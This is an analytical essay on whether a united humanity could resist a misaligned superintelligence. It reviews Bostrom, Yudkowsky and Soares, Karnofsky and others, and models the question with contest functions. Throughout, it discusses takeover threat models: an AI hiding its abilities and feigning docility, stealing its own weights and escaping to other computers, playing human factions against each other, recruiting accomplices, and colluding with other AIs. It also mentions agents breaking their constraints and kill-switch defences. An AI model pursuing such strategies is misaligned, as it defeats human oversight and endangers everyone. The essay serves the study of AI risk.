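# Whether human unity would make any difference against a superintelligence with a decisive advantage

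## What do "decisive advantage" and "human unity" mean here?

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of copies acting as one, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who study AI risk worry most about a misaligned superintelligence, whose goals conflict with what its makers and other people want. Such a system might try to seize control of the world, and writers disagree about whether uniting against it would make any difference. Some think it would beat a united humanity as surely as a divided one, while others think joint action could stop it, at least for a time. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "decisive advantage" and "human unity" mean.

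A takeover means that an AI system gains lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* defines defeat similarly, to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His definition excludes subtle manipulation, though an AI could use manipulation to take over.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years. KatjaGrace (2014) writes in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that a faster takeoff would leave a bigger gap between the leading AI project and all the others. The gap also depends on how progress is spread over the takeoff. Bostrom imagines two projects that each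 need a year to get from human level to superintelligence, with one six months behind the other. If progress is slow for nine months and explosive for the last three, the leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the explosive part.

### A decisive advantage over whom?

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the same 2014 book. In KatjaGrace's wording, it is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". "Decisive advantage" is short for this term.

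Domination requires more than the ability to destroy. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from every existing or future attack. An AI that wrecked civilisation but was destroyed in the process would never have held a decisive advantage.

Great ability is not enough either, unless it is directed toward one end. KatjaGrace describes an AI program whose copies are together far more capable than the rest of humanity, but different parties across society control them for their own purposes. The program as a whole has no strategy and dominates nobody. The definition of superintelligence above therefore includes only copies that act as one.

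An actor can also have a decisive advantage and not use it. The usual example is the United States in the years just after 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons. In the comments on KatjaGrace's summary, one reader argues that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The dispute seems hard to settle, because an unused advantage leaves little evidence about whether it was decisive.

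Being much stronger doesn't guarantee success either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States failed to get the government it wanted despite its far greater power. But Mateusz is asking whether a state could use AI to impose its values on other countries without unacceptable moral harm. A misaligned AI might not care about moral harm, so these wars are weaker evidence about AI takeover than they might seem. Mateusz also accepts that an AI might be able to take over civilisation even if it couldn't reliably help one country against another.

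This leaves open whom the advantage must be sufficient against. The claim that unity would not help means something quite different under each of the two natural answers.

A decisive advantage in what might be called the united-world sense is enough to defeat all people acting together. Cold Takes uses this sense when it says that an AI attack "could succeed against the combined forces of the entire world". By definition, unity would not help against an AI with this advantage. People still disagree about whether any AI would gain it, and how long an AI would fall short of it.

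In the actual-world sense, a decisive advantage is one that is sufficient against the world as it is, rivalries included. The EA Forum entry leans this way, since it treats a decisive advantage as relative to the agent's situation. Its example is a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The example covers only technology, but whether an AI's opponents trust one another is as much a part of its situation as what weapons they have. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, describes roughly this kind of advantage. He suggests that an AI with a minuscule share of the world's resources might win by advising some humans in a war against others, and end up ruling both. Such an advantage may depend on there being human factions to play off against each other, in which case unity might stop it from being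 decisive.

It is not entirely clear whether Bostrom means an advantage over a united world. His definition does not mention whether the opposition is united. But his book also describes "superpowers", which are strategically important tasks at which an AI greatly excels. An AI has the superpower of technology research or economic productivity only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. That is close to the united-world sense. It is a demanding standard, because only a perfectly united world could use everybody's combined capabilities, and the actual world uses much less. For strategy and hacking, Bostrom requires only that the AI's skill be high compared with that of other agents, such as its rivals or computer security experts, which leaves the question open.

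The two senses can lead to very different estimates of what an AI would need. In a guest passage in KatjaGrace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter objects that matching a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answers that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. Both count the opposition as if it were united, and the team would need an even smaller increase if it were not.

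An AI can have a decisive advantage in the actual-world sense but not in the united-world sense. Suppose the world consists of three blocs of countries, each with a strength of 30, and an AI with a strength of 40. The stronger side always wins a fight and loses no strength in it. The blocs distrust one another, so when the AI attacks one, the other two mistake it for a rival's weapon and wait to see what happens. The AI defeats the blocs one at a time, 40 to 30, and controls the world. If the three blocs had fought together from the start, the AI would have lost, 40 to 90. Any two of them would have been enough to defeat it. An AI with a strength of 100 would win whether or not the blocs united.

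### What unity consists of

Human unity means that states and other major groups share information, act on a common plan and refuse separate deals with the AI. It does not require a world government. Splitting it into four components is useful for most purposes, because a world can easily have some without the others.

One kind of unity is shared information. In the invented case, one bloc might notice strange traffic on its networks while another notices an unexplained order for computer chips. Neither observation is alarming alone. Cold Takes expects that even when AI systems are plainly gathering resources and seeking independence, the full scale of the threat could remain unclear. If so, a good deal may depend on whether people share what they notice.

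Common command is the ability to settle on one plan and have everyone carry it out. A joint military staff would provide it, but so might a plan that governments agree on in advance, with a part for each. Without common command, the blocs could know exactly what was happening and still spend the crucial week arguing about whose forces should move.

Joint denial of resources means that people together cut the AI off from things it needs and they control, such as data centres, electricity and money. Unlike common command, which gets people to do something, denial mostly requires them to stop doing something profitable. People who help the AI can also undermine the denial. Cold Takes describes AI systems recruiting human allies who rent servers and buy property on their behalf. Denial works only until AI systems become self-sufficient, meaning they can keep their power, chips and machines running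 and growing without human labour.

The remaining component is refusal of separate deals, meaning that no bloc accepts safety or favours from the AI in return for helping it or standing aside. The offers might be attractive. Cold Takes mentions a promise of better treatment once the AI systems are in charge, and a bargain with some government to help defend a piece of territory.

Unity in this sense concerns states and large groups, and even with a high degree of it, some individuals could still help an AI. This may matter a lot, because Bostrom thinks a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough for a superintelligence to complete its secret preparations.

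The alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War is an example of partial unity. The allies had a common enemy in Germany and did some planning together, but they shared very little information. Bostrom recalls that the Americans hid their atomic bomb project from the Soviets and the British hid their success in breaking the German Enigma code. Governments could also do the opposite, publishing everything they know about an AI and then each negotiating with it in private.

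The conquerors in Kokotajlo's post sometimes fought other Spaniards. Hernán Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him during his conquest of Mexico, and Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war against fellow Spaniards in Peru. Kokotajlo supposes that the conquerors "were united in the ways that mattered", without saying which ways. This is a guess, but it suggests that "how united were they?" is too coarse a question, for the AI's side as well as for ours.

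### When unity could act

People could be united before a superintelligence exists, while it is gaining strength, or after it has become dominant, and unity would serve a different purpose at each stage.

Before the system exists, a united world might decide not to build it, or might build it more slowly. That could well be the most valuable effect of unity, but it concerns how likely such a system is to appear, which is a different question. In a contest with a system that already exists, earlier unity matters through what it left behind, which might include an emergency plan, a record of where the large data centres are, or a habit among governments of believing each other's warnings.

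The important period is the window between the moment people could first recognise the threat and the moment the AI's advantage becomes decisive. Governments might or might not be able to act together within it. The window may open later than the AI starts to gain strength. In the sequence Bostrom sketches, an AI first improves itself, then prepares covertly, hiding its abilities and pretending to be docile, and only then acts openly. If people noticed nothing until the AI acted openly, its advantage could already be decisive, and the window might never open. Shared information is the component of unity that could open it sooner.

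After the AI is dominant, unity would have to undo a takeover instead of preventing one. This fails by definition if the AI has an advantage in the united-world sense. An advantage in the actual-world sense is less simple, because it can turn into a united-world one. If the AI in the three-bloc example now gains the strength of each bloc it beats, it has 70 after its first victory, and the two remaining blocs have 60 between them. An alliance that would have won comfortably at the beginning is too weak after a single defeat.

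### The comparison

The test of whether unity makes a difference is to hold the AI fixed, change only how united people are, and compare the outcomes. In terms of probabilities, the quantity of interest is

P(takeover, if people are divided) − P(takeover, if people are united)

for the same AI in both terms. In the invented case the AI with a strength of 40 is certain to win against divided blocs and certain to lose against united ones, so the difference is 1. For the AI with a strength of 100 it is 0. Real cases would presumably fall somewhere in between, and nothing in the set-up prevents the difference from being negative, which would mean that unity made people easier to defeat.

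Holding the AI fixed means giving it the same abilities, goals and starting resources in both worlds. A fair comparison must still let the AI act differently in each, because a capable planner facing a united world might hide for longer or put more effort into breaking up the alliance. The comparison can also be limited to a single component of unity, for example by asking what would change if governments shared all their information but stayed as divided as before in every other respect.

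Nobody can run this experiment, so the evidence has to come from models, crisis exercises and history, where it is rarely possible to change one thing at a time. Kokotajlo recounts that the Inca empire was in the middle of both a civil war and a devastating plague when Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

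## Why might a united humanity lose just as surely as a divided one?

Some writers think that a misaligned superintelligence would have a decisive advantage in the united-world sense, so people would lose to it whether or not they worked together. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The system out-plans people in every field that matters.
2. It acts openly only when it expects to win.
3. It can use methods that people cannot foresee, so they cannot prepare against them.
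4. Only another superintelligence could stop it.
5. Unity adds human effort but no superintelligence.

The conclusion is that unity leaves the outcome unchanged.

Premises 4 and 5 alone imply that people would lose whether or not they united. Premise 4 is that only a superintelligence could stop the system, and premise 5 is that uniting doesn't give people one. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly reasons for believing premise 4, so someone could accept that the system would be cleverer, more patient and more inventive than people and still think that people acting together could stop it.

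### The chess comparison

The best-known version of the argument is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, lists the objections answered in Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", including the objection that even a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage.

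Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, though they don't claim to know how. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that they separate "easy calls" about the future from "hard calls", which nobody can make reliably. Their example is the chess program Stockfish. It is an easy call that Stockfish will beat any human, but predicting each of its moves is a hard call because a spectator would have to play as well as it does. A committee of ordinary players would presumably lose to Stockfish too, though how well a crowd does against a champion depends on how much better the champion is.

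Someone playing chess against Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing how it will happen. This answers a common objection, that we should doubt an AI could defeat everyone if no one can explain in detail how. The comparison is much weaker evidence that an AI would in fact defeat humanity, because war differs from chess in several ways.

Chess players start with equal forces. If Stockfish had only a king and two pawns, it would lose to an ordinary player with a full set of pieces. At the start of a contest with a new superintelligence, people would hold nearly all the armies, factories and power stations, and the superintelligence would have to make up for that with skill. We can't learn from chess how much skill this would take. Our confidence in Stockfish also comes from its long record of games against people, and no superintelligence has ever fought anyone.

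Chess may understate the danger in one respect, because its rules don't let a player invent new pieces during the game, while a side in a war can invent new weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would be the one to do so. They compare the battle to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military, in a passage quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the national security publication Lawfare. But the comparison assumes that the AI already has its modern weapons, and much of the disagreement is about how it would get them.

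Chess players can also see the whole board, while in war both sides hide things. That would help an AI preparing in secret, but the AI would also have to plan without knowing everything people knew or how they would react. Skill can't remove all of that uncertainty. In poker, where players hide their cards, the best player in the world loses to amateurs far more often than the best chess player does.

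Even in a game with fixed rules and no hidden information, a much stronger player can have a blind spot. In *I Am Going To Hit AI With A Hammer*, the blogger kingcnut describes AtakGo, a program that always beats KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. AtakGo is so bad at Go that children can beat it. It beats KataGo by leading it into positions where KataGo is far ahead and passes its turn at the wrong moment. So even if A beats B and B beats C, A may still lose to C.

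Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* with a flat "No", but they have in mind weaknesses from films, like an inability to understand love. The weakness of the Go program KataGo is nothing like that. A better answer is that we would probably not get many practice rounds against a superintelligence, whereas people can practise against a Go program as often as they like. A superintelligence might also find and repair its blind spots before we could exploit them.

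### Does the system out-plan people in every field that matters?

Premise 1 is more demanding if the system must out-plan humanity collectively than if it must only out-plan each individual human. In *Book Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes passages where Yudkowsky and Soares use two standards close together. They say they worry about AI that is "smarter than humanity collectively", but they would call an AI superintelligent once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which is easier to achieve. An AI might be better than the best chemist at chemistry and the best general at strategy without being able to out-think all the world's chemists and generals working together.

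If an AI meets only the individual standard, people might catch up with it in planning by pooling their efforts, since large groups have solved many problems in science and engineering that no single person could have. They can't catch up this way with an AI that meets the collective standard, because that standard already includes everyone's brains. So the argument holds only for an AI that meets the collective standard, and an AI could count as a superintelligence for some time before it does.

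Kraus raises a different objection, that intelligence is not the same as power. An AI that knew exactly what weapon it wanted would still have to develop it, and this may take experiments that thinking faster does not speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast.

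They still think the limit would be weaker than it looks, because a clever enough planner can often replace an experiment with thought. It might find the answer in old data, run many quick, unreliable tests in place of a slow one, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. One of their examples is general relativity, which waited eight years for its test during a solar eclipse. Careful thinkers didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Another example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget.

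These examples are not equally strong. The genome project was supposed to take 15 years and cost $3 billion, and it finished only 13 percent sooner and 10 percent under budget. More impressively, improved methods let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years. Einstein's case shows how far a brilliant mind can get with existing data when the goal is a correct theory, but a new weapon has many parts that all have to work, and existing data may reveal less about them.

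The pace of AI research would determine how quickly a human-level system became a superintelligence. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each employee, multiplying the amount of thinking by 900. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, although AI could get significantly more out of each experiment. Five interviews are limited evidence, but like the shopping trip, they suggest that the speed-up may be large, though much smaller than the increase in thinking.

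Premise 1 therefore seems plausible for planning, once the AI is capable enough, but less certain for building things. Kraus doubts that a moderately superhuman AI could easily invent the self-copying microscopic factories in the book's takeover story.

### Does it act openly only when it expects to win?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can we just pull the plug?* that an AI smarter than people would have good reason to hide its plans until people could no longer respond. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, the AI might already be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

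Karnofsky, who by then worked at the AI company Anthropic, described a similar strategy in a July 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He suggested that an AI's ideal plan might be to do nothing at all. If it were helpful and honest for long enough, people would put it in charge of more and more, and "things are over before they start".

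But waiting is risky for the AI. Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a company might replace it with a newer model that doesn't share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this could create a deadline. The AI might then try to influence the training of its successors, and people might catch it doing so.

Fear of being shut down could also make an AI act early. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a security dilemma, in which each side's fear of the other makes both less safe. People might worry that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, while the AI worried that they were about to switch it off. Each could have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. An AI that expected to be shut down next week might sensibly gamble on a takeover with a 20 percent chance of success. So premise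 2 is probably too strong. A rational AI acts openly when acting looks better than waiting, which might be before it can expect to win, and an AI that does expect to win may be wrong.

Rendall and colleagues cite AI agents that knowingly broke rules designed to constrain them, including OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. These agents were not superintelligent and there is no sign they were attempting a takeover, so they are poor evidence about how a very patient planner would behave. But they suggest that less capable systems may give people warnings.

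People might not act on the warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when AI companies saw models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model), the companies found reasons to dismiss each incident. By September 2026 the companies were taking the problem more seriously. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), they were experimenting with layers of defences to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their resources. Powerful systems run on many computers, so no single switch would turn them off, and researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

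Premise 2 also implies that unity could delay an AI's attack. If the AI would need more strength to beat a united world than a divided one, it would have to wait longer before it expected to win. It might win in the end either way, but something could go wrong for it in the meantime.

### Do unforeseeable methods make preparation useless?

One argument for premise 3 is that large differences in ability have tended to come with surprising technology. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a system as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now. He thought these would probably give a decisive advantage over everyone else.

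Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people can't currently conceive of. They answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the threat because they can't picture it. But it doesn't show that preparation is useless, and the virus example suggests otherwise. Long before anyone knew what a virus was, people isolated smallpox patients, and this helped. They only needed to know that the disease spread between people who were close together. In the same way, people might not know what an AI would build but still know that it would need computers, electricity and materials.

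Premise 3 proves too much if it means that people can do nothing about methods they can't foresee. Secure data centres and monitoring would then be as useless as unity, even against an AI only slightly better than its makers, because that AI would also have some unforeseeable ideas. But nobody thinks that every unforeseeable idea is enough to conquer the world. For the argument to work, the AI's methods would have to be good enough to defeat every general precaution, and the fact that people can't foresee them doesn't show that they would be.

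The dispute over nuclear weapons has the same difficulty. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving a country unable to retaliate. Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That may be so, but the gorillas couldn't be confident that the humans would succeed either. If the subject is beyond human understanding, the right response is uncertainty, which isn't enough to conclude that unity makes no difference.

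The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies mostly on methods that people can foresee. An AI called Sable steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It makes itself superintelligent and invents microscopic factories only after the pandemic starts. Kraus points out that people could make each early step harder, with tighter security at AI companies and laboratories and with cheap AI models that constantly monitor more capable ones.

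Kraus also finds the story's human characters implausibly passive. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. The defences and public warnings that Axios describes suggest that the real world was already more alert than that in September 2026. It may not have been alert enough, but the story isn't good evidence about how a world looking for such a system would fare.

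A weaker version of premise 3 is easier to defend. Some of the AI's methods would surprise people, and defences designed against particular methods would sometimes fail. Preparation would then be less reliable but still worthwhile.

### Could only another superintelligence stop it?

Rendall and colleagues make a claim close to premise 4, that people could no more keep control of a superintelligence bent on resisting them than small children could control an adult, or gorillas a human. For this comparison they cite Anthony Aguirre, who writes in Keep The Future Human that people "absolutely will not control" superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people could improve themselves enough to compete. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer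 "No" to the question of whether enhanced humans could keep pace with AI.

Thirty children aged four who agree on everything are not much better than one at out-planning an adult, because they don't understand what the adult is doing and so have little worth telling each other. If people understood a superintelligence as poorly as these children understand the adult, pooling information and agreeing on a plan would achieve very little.

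But the adult in this comparison is also bigger and stronger than the children, can move around freely and knows how to use everything in the house. A new superintelligence might start out more like an adult in a locked room, with the children holding the only key. A clever adult could well talk them into opening the door. Rendall and colleagues expect a superintelligence to do something similar, either persuading people to leave it plugged in or spreading copies of itself over the internet. Still, the adult would have to get out first, and the children could at least agree not to open the door.

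The gorilla comparison has a similar gap. Humans dominate gorillas because they have tools, large numbers, and knowledge built up over thousands of years. A lone human with no tools would do badly in a fight with a gorilla. A superintelligence would learn most of what people know from its training, but it would still have to get the tools.

So premise 4, that nobody weaker can stop the AI, doesn't follow from premise 1, that it out-plans everyone, unless better planning outweighs everything else that decides such a contest. This could be true if the gap in planning is large enough and the AI has enough time to turn plans into equipment, but it could be false when the AI is new or its opponents control nearly everything it needs.

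Another gap in the argument is that humans might have help from other AIs. Kraus expects that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence appears, and some of them might resist it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggests that several responsible companies could use their AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones, and that having 90 percent of the resources on the side of good has usually been enough to win. No single defender would need to match the superintelligence.

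Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer the defending systems either, so the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus answers that aligning AI systems may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. This seems to be one of the main cruxes. Premise 4 looks doubtful if a large share of weaker AIs would side with people, but much more plausible if nearly all of them would join the superintelligence.

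### Does unity add only human effort?

Unity could change which AI systems people have on their side and how well those systems work together. For example, three countries might each have a defensive AI that is too weak alone, and use these AIs against each other until they reach an agreement. This is a possible objection to premise 5, which otherwise looks like the safest of the five because an agreement between governments is not itself a superintelligence.

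Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, thinks people will have capable defenders anyway. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. One of LeCun's premises is that an AI trying to manipulate someone will have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart. Another is that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. LeCun could therefore accept that only a superintelligence can stop a superintelligence and still expect people to be safe. In this picture, people have defenders because the technology spreads among many competitors, which does not require much unity.

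The picture fails if one system pulls far ahead before its breakthroughs spread, or if the assistants aren't loyal. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also puts his hopes in defensive technology. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* observes that he accepts the AI 2027 scenario's fast timeline for the sake of argument and disputes only the final takeover.

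Unity might also weaken the AI, for example by cutting off supplies it still gets from people. Premise 5 leaves this out because it covers only what unity adds to the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares think unity matters enormously at an earlier stage, since they call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. They are pessimistic about what people could do together once it exists.

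### Outnumbered instead of outwitted

Karnofsky's 2022 version of the argument doesn't rely on premise 1. In the Cold Takes post that defined "defeat", he argues that AI systems no more capable than humans could beat everyone if there were enough of them.

The key fact is that creating an AI takes much more computing power than running it. Once a company has trained a human-level system, it can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimated how many with two numbers. Training would take about 10^30 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and running one copy would take about 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives

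10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The computing power that trained the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. Cold Takes compares this with the US armed forces, which have less than a hundredth as many people, including reserves.

Karnofsky adjusted both numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used the human brain and other "biological anchors" to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. He assumed human-level AI would arrive around 2036. His figure for running a copy was a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training was about ten times the computing power the report expected to be available by that year. He said a later arrival date would have meant more copies.

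The number of copies depends heavily on these assumptions. If training took 10^27 FLOP and running a copy still took 10^14 FLOP per second, there would be only about 300,000 copies. That many could staff a large company or a small army, but they would not rival human civilisation.

No later number directly replaces Karnofsky's 2022 figure, but two can be set beside it. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, which is 1,500 times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. This isn't a direct test of his estimate, because it counts copies serving customers, not the number that GPT-5's training computers could have run, and GPT-5 couldn't do everything a remote worker can. It is also more than a year old. In the later 80,000 Hours interview,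 Karnofsky himself speaks of getting "millions of person-years" of work from a few months with human-level AI. He was talking about useful safety research and not making a new estimate, but millions is much less than hundreds of millions.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't put much weight on such counts, since they doubt that one copy will ever be much like one person. But they argue that if a million copies were enough for a takeover, little time would pass between the first AI that was smart enough and its millionth copy. They also think that an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" could win, as AI Frontiers explains, because it could copy itself almost instantly, coordinate its copies, and work without rest and much faster than people.

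At first, even 300 million AI copies would equal only about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at about 5 billion. The copies would outnumber people only after they had earned money to rent more computers and found ways to run more copies on each one. He expected that this could quickly lead to billions of copies.

Karnofsky's version of the argument gives less support than it might seem to the conclusion that a united humanity would lose just as surely, because if the AI wins by numbers and resources, humanity's numbers and resources matter too. An AI population equal to 300 million skilled workers, acting as one, could be a match for any single country but not for all of them together. Karnofsky answers that AI systems around the world, including the ones people were relying on for help, might coordinate against humans. He gives the same reply to the idea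 that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect people, saying that the total strength of AIs relative to humans is what matters. This reply requires the AIs to be united across companies and countries, which the 2022 post assumes in order to ask what would follow.

In 2025, Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether takeover would be easy or hard for a superintelligence. Karnofsky said it could be either, depending mostly on how advanced AI was at the time and how many AIs took part. He guessed that many of the difficulties would come from coordination between AIs at different companies. If almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons, he thought people would be in a great deal of trouble, especially if the AIs were very superhuman. But he also thought people might be able to make takeover "really hard or basically impossible" while AI was still around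 human level.

Karnofsky also thought that an engineered pandemic would be one of an AI's worst strategies at this early stage, because it would make everyone angry and alert, and they could then slow AI down, shut it off or trust it with less. In the Sable story, by contrast, the pandemic helps the AI and nobody works out who caused it. If Karnofsky is right, an early AI would have good reason to avoid provoking a united response.

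### Strength and timing

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are mainly about the AI's strength, meaning how well it plans, how surprising its methods are, and whether anything weaker could stop it. Premise 2, that the AI won't reveal itself until it is ready, is about timing. Premise 5 is about people, but it also depends on timing, because the AI systems people could use in the contest will change from year to year.

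The claims about the AI's strength also depend on timing. None of them is true of today's AI, so each would have to become true later, perhaps at different times. An AI might out-plan any individual before it could out-plan everyone together, and it might do both before it had built anything dangerous. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones too powerful to stop. If the change is abrupt, all the claims could become true almost at once. If it is gradual, there could be a period when the AI was already dangerous but people could still beat it by acting together.

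Current evidence may not settle this. Koçak and colleagues examined 209 conclusions about existential risk and found that opponents disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and rarely about present facts. LeCun and the pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed about the current state of the technology but differed over how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

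The case of the three blocs shows how much timing can matter even if the strength claims are all eventually true. Each bloc has a strength of 30. Suppose the AI starts with 10 and doubles every month. After two months it has 40, enough to beat divided blocs one at a time. To beat united blocs it needs more than 90, which it has only after four months. Suppose also that in each month before it is ready, people have a one in five chance of discovering it, and that they defeat it if they do. The chance that it stays hidden long enough is 0.8² = 0.64 against divided blocs and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 against united ones. Unity makes a takeover 23 percentage points less likely, although the AI would eventually have been strong enough to beat everyone. If its strength doubled every hour instead, with the same monthly chance of discovery, unity would delay it by only two hours and reduce the risk by less than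 a tenth of a percentage point.

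## How large must the advantage be before unity stops mattering?

In the example of the three blocs, the stronger side always wins, so unity either decides the outcome or makes no difference. In real conflicts, luck and mistakes sometimes let the weaker side win. Economists who study conflict use a formula called a contest function to turn the relative strengths of two sides into each side's chance of winning. We can use such a formula to ask how much unity would raise humanity's chance of winning against an AI that is two, ten, or a hundred times as strong as a divided humanity.

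The best-known contest function comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study competition for political favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies it to wars, lawsuits and even sibling rivalry. For two sides it is

p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Here p₁ is side 1's chance of winning, C₁ and C₂ are the resources the two sides put into the contest, and m measures how much being stronger matters. If m is 1, a side with twice the resources is twice as likely to win as its opponent. If m is 2, it is four times as likely. As m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win, which is the assumption behind the three blocs. Hirshleifer points out that Lanchester's equations, a standard model of military combat, rest on the same assumption.

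Hirshleifer notes that one could multiply each side's resources by a measure of how effectively it uses them, so "strength" can include an AI's skill as well as numbers of soldiers or dollars. In a survey of contest functions, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that Tullock's formula follows from several quite different sets of assumptions. That is a reason to start with the formula, but not evidence that a conflict with a superintelligence would follow it.

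### An illustration

The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate. Let R be the AI's strength divided by the strength of a divided humanity. Let U be the number by which unity multiplies human strength, so that U is 1 if people are divided, and suppose it is 2 if they are united. With m = 2, Tullock's formula gives people a chance of winning equal to

1 / (1 + (R/U)²)

| AI's strength (R) | People's chance if divided | People's chance if united | Gain in percentage points |
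|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 10 | 1% | 3.8% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03 |

Unity helps most when the two sides are close to equal. The largest possible gain is 33 percentage points, at R ≈ 1.4, where unity raises the human chance of winning from one third to two thirds. The gain also shrinks if the AI is weak, because people would probably win anyway. At R = 0.5, unity raises their chance only from 80 to 94 percent.

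Unity makes people about four times as likely to win at both R = 10 and R = 100, but the absolute gain almost vanishes when the AI is very strong, because the chance of winning is tiny either way. So unity can quadruple humanity's chances against an AI a hundred times as strong and still make practically no difference.

There is no exact point at which unity stops mattering. The gain falls below one percentage point when R is about 17. But if losing meant that everyone died, even the 0.03-point gain at R = 100 would save about 2.5 million lives in expectation. Whether that counts as "no difference" depends on what people would have to give up to unite and what else they could do with the effort.

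The answer also depends a lot on U, and the value of 2 is arbitrary. If a divided humanity would let the AI fight ten equal blocs one at a time, U might be closer to 10. Unity would then raise the human chance at R = 10 from 1 percent to 50 percent, and the gain would stay above one percentage point until R was nearly 100. The 50 percent chance and the R of nearly 100 would both be much lower if quarrelling governments cooperated well enough once an AI attacked them.

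The gains also depend on m. With m = 1, which leaves more to luck, the gains at the three values of R are about 17, 8 and 1 points. With m = 4, they are about 44 points, a sixth of a point, and practically zero. The more reliably strength decides a contest, the more the gains from unity are concentrated where the two sides are nearly equal.

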